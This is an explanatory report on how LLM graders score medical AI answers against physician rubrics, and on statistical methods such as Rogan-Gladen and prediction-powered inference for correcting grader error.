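The models were much cheaper than clinicians in either language. Williams and colleagues report that a clinician's grading cost $9.17 per answer, about 75 times as much as Claude's 12 cents. But they seem to count a question and its answers as one "pair", so the clinicians' fee may have covered all the answers to a question. In that case, clinicians would cost roughly 13 times as much as Claude.

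### From a score to a checklist

A physician who scores an answer's completeness from 1 to 5 must first decide what a complete answer would contain. A rubric specifies this in advance as separate criteria, which the grader marks as met or not met. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative for harmful advice.

Suppose a patient describes a fever and has a new heart murmur, which can be signs of endocarditis. An invented rubric might look like this:

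| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Raises endocarditis as a possibility | +5 |
| Recommends blood cultures before antibiotics | +4 |
| Advises going to hospital the same day | +3 |
| Suggests taking leftover antibiotics at home | −6 |

An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 8 of the 12 available points, or 67%. If it also suggests leftover antibiotics, its score drops to 2 of 12, or 17%.

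Much of this work is modelled on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. The benchmark also has 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations and cover behaviour that physicians agreed was important, such as referring emergencies.

Physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on the consensus criteria. Two physicians usually marked each combination of answer and criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

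OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with individual physicians instead of a majority. It used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a grader can't do well just by favouring the more common mark. The physicians' marks were 77% "met", and a grader that always chose "met" would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was not very close in either case.

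Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%) or when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%). Rewording a criterion can't reduce disagreement caused by a missing symptom or test result. But these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent, but this can't be checked because no physician marked the same answer twice.

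### Three reports from each of 53 conditions

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked each medical criterion to a passage in a guideline or other medical source. In one part of their benchmark, models interpret 365 real laboratory reports covering 53 conditions. To check their grader, which runs on gpt-oss-120b, they drew three reports at random from each condition, or 159 in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to these reports produced 1,296 judgments. Three senior physicians, who had not helped write the criteria, marked all of them without seeing the grader's marks or one another's.

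This stratified sample gives a condition with three reports as much weight as one with 20, so the researchers would need to reweight the results to describe all 365 reports. Three reports also give only about 24 judgments per condition, too few to show whether the grader performs poorly on a particular disease.

The grader's kappa against the majority of the three physicians was 0.861. The researchers also compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth physician's verdict where those two disagreed, and the average kappa was 0.810.

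| Type of criterion | Judgments | Grader's kappa | Physicians' average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant findings | 174 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Calculation | 120 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Finding the right evidence | 318 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 153 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Critical errors | 297 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| All | 1,296 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

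The physicians did better only on critical errors, such as misusing a diagnostic threshold or altering a test result. According to counts reconstructed from the published figures, the majority found 17 critical errors in DeepSeek's answers. The grader caught 14 of them and raised three false alarms. The 95% Wilson interval for the share it catches runs from about 59% to 94%. This weakness matters because a single critical error reduces an answer's score to zero, so a grader that misses one can give a good score to an answer that should get zero.

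The check covered answers from only one of the benchmark's ten ranked systems, DeepSeek. It also left out the standardized scenarios, which are shorter written cases that supply 49% of the benchmark's points. Baichuan-M4, the top-ranked system overall, scored 0.658 on those scenarios, and the next-best scored 0.453. If the grader scores Baichuan-M4's answers too high because of how they are written, this check would not detect it.

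### Is the comparison with physicians fair?

Comparing the grader with a three-physician majority and each physician with only two peers would normally favour the grader, because a majority makes fewer random mistakes. The fourth physician largely removes this advantage by deciding cases where the two peers disagree. When the peers agree, a third vote could not change the result, so each physician is always compared with what would have been the majority verdict of the two peers and the fourth physician.

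Suppose the grader and every physician are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. Under this method, the grader and the physicians would each match their reference about 88% of the time. The comparison is reasonably fair if the fourth physician was about as accurate as the others and marked the disputed criteria independently. Zhao and colleagues could make it fairer by scoring the grader against the same three references as the physicians.

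Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, build a formal test on this idea. Suppose three physicians and a grader each mark 100 answers:

1. Leave out physician A, and check whether A's mark or the grader's is closer to the other two physicians' marks on each answer.
2. Suppose they tie on 88 answers, the grader is closer on eight, and A is closer on four. The grader does at least as well as A on 96 answers, and A does at least as well as the grader on 92.
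3. Test whether the grader's rate is significantly higher than A's after subtracting a margin from A's rate, because physicians cost more.
4. Repeat with physicians B and C. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the physicians, which here means two of the three.

With a generous margin, a grader can pass the test while being somewhat worse than the physicians. The test works best when the same physicians mark every answer, which HealthBench's 186 physicians did not do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require this. It replaces one human mark on each item with the grader's and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an allowed amount. About 100 items are often enough.

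*JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, made a less fair comparison. Its two physicians had a balanced F1 (the same as macro F1) of 0.756 with each other. All nine candidate graders scored higher against the final labels, from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B. But adjudication had already removed some of the physicians' mistakes from those labels. Against the same labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader. That comparison favours the physicians, since their own marks helped determine the labels.

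The fair comparison is with a physician who did not help set the labels. If physicians make independent mistakes, agreement of about 76% implies that each is right about 86% of the time. An outside physician would then match the final labels about 82% of the time if the adjudicators were as accurate as the other physicians, or 84% if they were always right. About half of the criteria were met, so the physician's F1 would be similar. The best four graders, at about 0.85, would score slightly higher than that physician, and GPT-6.1-Sol would score lower.

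A smaller comparison in the same study had the opposite result. On 52 of the original English conversations, where nobody had cleaned up the labels, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, below the physicians' agreement of 0.728 with each other.

All nine graders were also stricter than the final Japanese labels. Qwen3.8-27B scored answers about 5 percentage points too low on average, and GPT-6.1-Sol about 22. Letting Qwen reason before grading lowered its F1 from 0.851 to between 0.820 and 0.825, so using more compute doesn't necessarily improve grading.

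### Correct marks under the wrong rules

A grader can apply a criterion correctly and still give a misleading score if the criterion doesn't suit the country. In one Japanese test, a user described chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, the right number for an ambulance in Japan. The answer scored 51% under a direct translation of the rubric, which asked for Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized not mentioning aspirin. It scored 84% under the version physicians adapted for Japan. Across 18 models, none of the 54 answers met the translated criterion on calling for help, but 48 met the adapted one.

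Physicians who had to follow the translated rubric would also mark the Brazilian number as missing, so checking the grader against them would not catch this error. To find it, researchers have to ask local physicians whether the criterion is right before asking whether the answer meets it.

For answers to conversations that were the same in both versions, 17.7% of the marks on reworded criteria changed. Some would have changed anyway, because the grader changed 7.3% of its marks when it regraded identical criteria. The models' overall ranking stayed similar, so a ranking can be stable even when many marks are wrong.

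The Japanese physicians also found mistakes in HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted eight points for good advice, telling a caller what to do while help was on the way. In another conversation, one criterion rewarded suggesting a skipped or split antidepressant dose, while another penalized recommending this without consulting a psychiatrist. Another criterion ended mid-sentence.

### Does splitting a judgment improve it?

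Splitting a judgment into separate criteria clearly makes agreement easier when a criterion concerns a fact. In the laboratory benchmark, the grader's kappa was 0.94 for calculations but 0.70 for applying evidence to the patient. The harder judgments still have to be made, some of them by the people who write the criteria and assign points to them.

High agreement also doesn't show that a criterion measures something useful. On average, the ten systems in that benchmark earned 17% of the points for finding the right evidence. Those criteria required an answer to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts hadn't asked for sources, so an answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points.

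A rubric also doesn't usually penalize a mistake its writers didn't foresee. In the endocarditis example, an answer could meet all three positive criteria but recommend a drug the patient is allergic to. None of the four criteria mentions allergies, so the answer would get full marks. A physician reading the whole answer might notice the mistake.

Small error rates also add up. The grader in the laboratory benchmark matched the majority on 94.5% of criteria, with about eight criteria per answer. If its mistakes were independent, it would mark every criterion correctly in only about 64% of answers (0.945⁸). Most wrong marks would change a score only slightly, but a wrong mark for a critical error could change it completely.

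Length also remains a problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter or longer answers, scores rose by about 6 percentage points for every additional 1,000 characters. Longer answers may contain more useful advice, but they also have more chances to mention something on the rubric.

A rubric makes errors easier to locate, which is a good reason to use one even if it doesn't make the total score more accurate. An overall kappa of 0.86 would have hidden the three missed critical errors, and a single quality score would not have shown that the models were losing points for failing to name a guideline.

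Comparing Claude's four criteria in Rwanda with GPT-4.1's near-physician agreement on HealthBench can't settle whether splitting a grade into specific criteria helps, because the studies used different questions, grader models and measures of agreement. A direct test could use the Rwandan answers. One group of clinicians would write specific criteria for each question, and the models would grade every answer twice, once with those criteria and once with the original 1-to-5 scales. A separate group of clinicians, who had seen neither the criteria nor the scales, would judge whether each answer was safe and useful enough to follow. If the rubric totals predicted those judgments better than the 1-to-5 scores did, splitting would have improved the grading. Greater agreement between the models and clinicians using the same rubric would not be enough to show this, because splitting may only make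 agreement easier.

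## From a hand-reviewed sample to a corrected accuracy figure

Most of these studies report how often the grader agreed with physicians but publish the grader's accuracy figure unchanged. The hand-reviewed sample also shows how often the grader accepts wrong diagnoses and rejects correct ones, which is enough to correct the figure and give it a realistic margin of error.

The examples below reuse the 100-case table from the first section. The grader made six false passes and four false fails, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. A diagnosis is "right" or "wrong" here according to the physicians' consensus.

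### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A grader passes most of the right diagnoses and some of the wrong ones, so its reported accuracy is

reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the grader in the example, it gives:

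| Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Error in the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 2 points too low |
| 82% | 80% | 2 points too high |
| 50% | 31% | 19 points too high |

The error in the measured accuracy depends on how accurate the diagnosing system is, because a grader can wrongly fail only correct diagnoses and wrongly pass only incorrect ones. For this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the system's true accuracy is about 86%, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker systems and understates that of stronger ones.

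The grader also makes systems look more alike than they are. The first two systems in the table are 12 points apart, but the grader shows a gap of 8. If its error rates are the same for both systems, the measured gap is 65% of the true gap (0.95 + 0.70 − 1).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, so the corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%. More than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

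An accurate diagnostic system causes the same problem because its wrong diagnoses are rare, like the rare disease. If the system is right 97% of the time, the grader in the example will fail about 7% of its answers, and about 70% of those failed answers will be correct.

The formula can also produce impossible results, such as a corrected accuracy of 103% if the grader passed 97% of a system's diagnoses. A grader with 95% sensitivity should not pass 97% of any large set of diagnoses, so either the sample gave a poor estimate of the sensitivity or the grader behaves differently on this system. The formula cannot be used when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader is then equally likely to pass right and wrong diagnoses.

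*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed for their estimate performs poorly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a later version of the interval, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

### Prediction-powered inference

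Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's pass rate over all cases and adds the average difference between the physicians and the grader in the sample:

corrected = grader's pass rate + average of (physicians − grader)

Suppose the grader passes 84% of 1,000 diagnoses, and physicians review a random 100 of them with the results in the example. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the physicians' score minus the grader's is 1 for each of the 4 false fails, −1 for each of the 6 false passes, and 0 for each agreement. The average difference is (4 − 6) / 100, or −2 percentage points, so the corrected accuracy is 82%.

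The margin of error has two parts, one for the differences in the sample and one for the grader's verdicts on all the cases:

1.96 × √(0.0996/100 + 0.1344/1,000) ≈ 6.6 points

Here 0.0996 is the variance of the differences and 0.1344 is the variance of the grader's verdicts (0.84 × 0.16). The physicians' 100 verdicts alone would give 80%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.16/100) ≈ 7.8 points. (The first formula treats the 100 cases as separate from the 1,000. When they are part of the 1,000, the margin is slightly smaller.)

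Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no verdicts another method is more precise. It takes the share of diagnoses that physicians accept among the grader's passes (76 of 82) and among its fails (4 of 18), and weights them by the grader's overall split:

0.84 × 76/82 + 0.16 × 4/18 ≈ 81.4%

The methods give these results on the same data:

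| Method | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate, uncorrected | 84.0% | ±2.3 points |
| Physicians' 100 verdicts alone | 80.0% | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 83.1% | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82.0% | ±6.6 points |
| Weighting by the grader's verdict | 81.4% | ±5.9 points |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin only because that margin ignores the grader's mistakes.

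The grader passed 82% of the sample but 84% of all the cases, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest. The three corrections adjust for this by different amounts. Prediction-powered inference adds the full two points to the physicians' 80%. Weighting adds only 1.4 points, because an extra pass from this grader is weak evidence of an extra right diagnosis. Rogan-Gladen adds 3.1 points, because it assumes that the grader's errors make the true difference look smaller. It also magnifies chance variation, so its margin of error is the widest.

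### When the grader adds little

With weighting, the grader's 1,000 verdicts narrow the margin of error as much as about 78 more physician reviews would. That is useful, but running the grader on more cases would add very little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample the physicians reviewed.

If the grader and the physicians pass similar shares of diagnoses, automated verdicts can reduce the number of physician reviews needed by at most a fraction of about kappa squared, no matter how many verdicts are collected. The maximum reduction is about 46% at a kappa of 0.68 and about 25% at a kappa of 0.5.

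Prediction-powered inference can give a wider margin of error than the physicians' verdicts alone when the grader's disagreements with physicians vary more than the physicians' own verdicts do. This is likely when nearly every diagnosis is right. If physicians accept 95% of diagnoses, 100 of their verdicts alone give a margin of about 4.3 points. Prediction-powered inference with the same grader gives about 5.1 points, and weighting gives about 3.7.

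Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. They used 10% of the human choices as the sample, or 41 to 49 for each pair of models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 grade the rest. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the most precise methods. But the usual formula would have given intervals about 25 points wide from the sampled human choices alone, so these graders seem to have added nothing. The sum of their sensitivity and specificity was between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is useless and 2 is perfect.

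The Rogan-Gladen correction is only worth using with a particularly good grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the same number of human verdicts alone, assuming unlimited automated grading and equal sensitivity and specificity. By its formula, sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 85% when the true accuracy is 50%, 89% when it is 80%, and 93% when it is 90%. None of the seven graders the paper tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

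### How many cases should physicians review?

The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen cases physicians would need to review for each of two margins of error, assuming that the true accuracy is 80% and that the grader from the example has marked 10,000 cases.

| Method | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' verdicts alone | 250 | 680 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 310 | 950 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 160 | 450 |
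| Weighting by the grader's verdict | 135 | 380 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 reviewed cases are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Researchers shouldn't use that sample size for a good diagnosing system, because the example has a corrected accuracy of zero. The grader marks 30% of answers correct, and its specificity is 70%, so it would mark that many correct even if every answer were wrong. The interval is narrow partly because accuracy can't be negative, which cuts off the lower half.

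Random sampling is the simplest design, but researchers can also sample the grader's passes and fails separately. In the first section's example with 50 of each, physicians accepted 46 of the passes and 11 of the fails. Weighting these results by the grader's 84% pass rate corrects the raw total of 57%:

0.84 × 46/50 + 0.16 × 11/50 ≈ 80.8%

The margin is about 6.8 points, wider than the 5.9 from a random sample of the same size. The even split is inefficient here because most of the uncertainty comes from the 840 passes. The best split would be about 77 passes and 23 fails, but that would hardly improve on random sampling.

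An even split also finds fewer false passes than a random sample of the same size. In the example, 50 passes would contain about four false passes, compared with six in a random sample of 100. The extra fails include many wrong diagnoses, but the grader has already caught those. Researchers mainly worried about false passes should review more of the grader's passes. Reviewing extra fails makes sense when the aim is to improve a grader that seems too strict, or when a random sample would contain very few fails.

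Physicians have to review some matches and some mismatches, whatever the split. The Doctronic study reviewed every mismatch but no matches, so the weighting formula is missing its larger term, the one for matches.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests choosing the sample by the physicians' verdict instead, to make the Rogan-Gladen estimate more precise. Researchers start with ten right and ten wrong diagnoses, estimate the grader's error rates, and use those rates to divide the remaining reviews between right and wrong diagnoses. For the grader in the example, this would mean about 68 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones.

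Nobody knows which diagnoses are wrong until physicians have reviewed them. Researchers could use answers that physicians have already marked in another study, or write wrong diagnoses themselves. But an invented wrong diagnosis may be easier to spot than a real mistake, which would make the grader's specificity look too high.

### Using the same error rates for another system

Each correction assumes that something measured in the sample is the same in the cases being corrected. For Rogan-Gladen, it is the grader's sensitivity and specificity. For prediction-powered inference, it is the average difference between the physicians' and the grader's judgments, and for weighting, it is the rates at which physicians accept the grader's passes and fails. If the sample is drawn at random from the same set of answers, all three assumptions hold except for sampling error. The corrections can give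 very different results when researchers apply an old sample to a new system.

Suppose the new system is right only 50% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The grader reports 62.5%, which Rogan-Gladen correctly reduces to 50%. Subtracting the old two-point difference gives 60.5%. Weighting by the old acceptance rates gives 66%, which is worse than no correction, because those rates came from a system that was right much more often and so overstate how often the new system's passes are correct. The earlier correction to MIRA's lead over physicians could come out at either 8 or 13 points depending on the same choice of assumption.

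This is the main argument for Rogan-Gladen and the reason *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it. But sensitivity and specificity can also change from one system to another, for example when a stronger system makes more near misses that a lenient grader marks as correct.

Suppose the grader's specificity is 90% on a weak system but only 50% on a strong one, and its sensitivity is 95% on both. If the strong system is right 90% of the time, its reported accuracy will be 90.5%. Correcting this with the weak system's specificity gives 94.7%, so the correction adds more than four points of error.

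Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this outside medicine. Language models graded answers by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it was 12.7 points behind in the grades from one grader, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large was much better at distinguishing right from wrong answers for Qwen than for Gemma, and the shared correction turned that difference into an apparent difference in accuracy.

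Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then put Gemma 3 anywhere from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which is nearly equivalent to weighting, correctly estimated that Gemma 3 was ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval still missed the true gap. No correction could help much, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added up to only 1.09, and a sum of 1 is no better than chance.

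The risk of using a shared correction was less obvious on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader's performance did not differ significantly between them. The correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. A comparison between diagnosing systems therefore needs a reviewed sample from each system, especially when their scores are close.

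### When the grader or the system changes

If only the grader changes, researchers can keep the physicians' verdicts and run the new grader on the same diagnoses, which takes no physician time. If the diagnosing system changes, physicians need to review a sample of its new answers.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that nobody used the physician-reviewed sample to build the grader. If a team rewrites the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the physicians' on 100 cases, it has fitted the grader to those cases, and a correction computed from them will probably be too small. The team could instead tune the instructions on half of the reviewed cases and keep the other half for the correction.

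Fiedler recommends that studies state whether their accuracy figures are corrected and report the grader's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. Studies that compare systems should also report how much the grader's performance differs between them. If it differs a lot, or the grader is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the best result. The four counts for each system fit in a small table and would let readers calculate most of this themselves.

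### Can the grader replace a physician?

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives a yes-or-no result rather than a corrected accuracy figure. It needs at least three physicians and usually 50 to 100 answers.

For comparisons with experts, Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2, which is generous. Suppose a grader is compared with each of three physicians in turn on 100 answers. In each comparison, the physician is closer to the other two physicians on 14 answers, the grader is closer on 4, and they tie on the rest. The grader passes the test even though it did worse than every physician.

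Results can also vary within a single task. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as asymmetry. A grader of diagnoses could similarly do well on appendicitis and badly on rare syndromes, and one overall test would hide the difference.

*AltRA-Test*, which allows different physicians to mark different answers, tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. One image dataset had known answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine setups at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

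The test's margin grows with disagreement among the human annotators, so a grader that guesses at random can pass when the annotators' agreement is close to zero. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends using the test only when chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2. The physicians in the Penda study had a kappa of 0.23 for diagnostic errors, just above that minimum.

Even a grader that is as good as a physician can give the wrong accuracy. Suppose the grader and every physician mark 90% of right diagnoses and 90% of wrong diagnoses correctly. The grader should pass the test easily. But if a diagnosing system is right 95% of the time, the grader will report

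0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

which is nine points too low. Researchers who use the test to justify an automated grader still need to correct its accuracy figure.

### Errors in the physician consensus

Every method in this section treats the physicians' verdict as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explicitly assumes that physicians either agree or settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.

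Suppose four of the 80 diagnoses the physicians accepted in the example were wrong for the patient, and the physicians were right about the other 96. The true accuracy in the sample is then 76%, but the corrections all estimate the physicians' 80%. Reviewing more cases would narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the grader also accepted those four diagnoses, its measured sensitivity would be higher than its true sensitivity.

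A larger panel removes some of these errors. If a system is right 95% of the time, a single physician who grades with 90% accuracy would report 86%, the same as the grader above. A majority vote of three such physicians would give about 92% if their mistakes were independent. Mistakes the physicians share and wrong reference diagnoses would remain.

In principle, researchers could also use Rogan-Gladen to correct for physicians' errors, by comparing their verdicts with biopsies, cultures or later visits for some of the patients. But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they are worried about. Physicians' error rates on those patients may not apply to patients who seemed straightforward, whose missed diagnoses are the least likely to be discovered.
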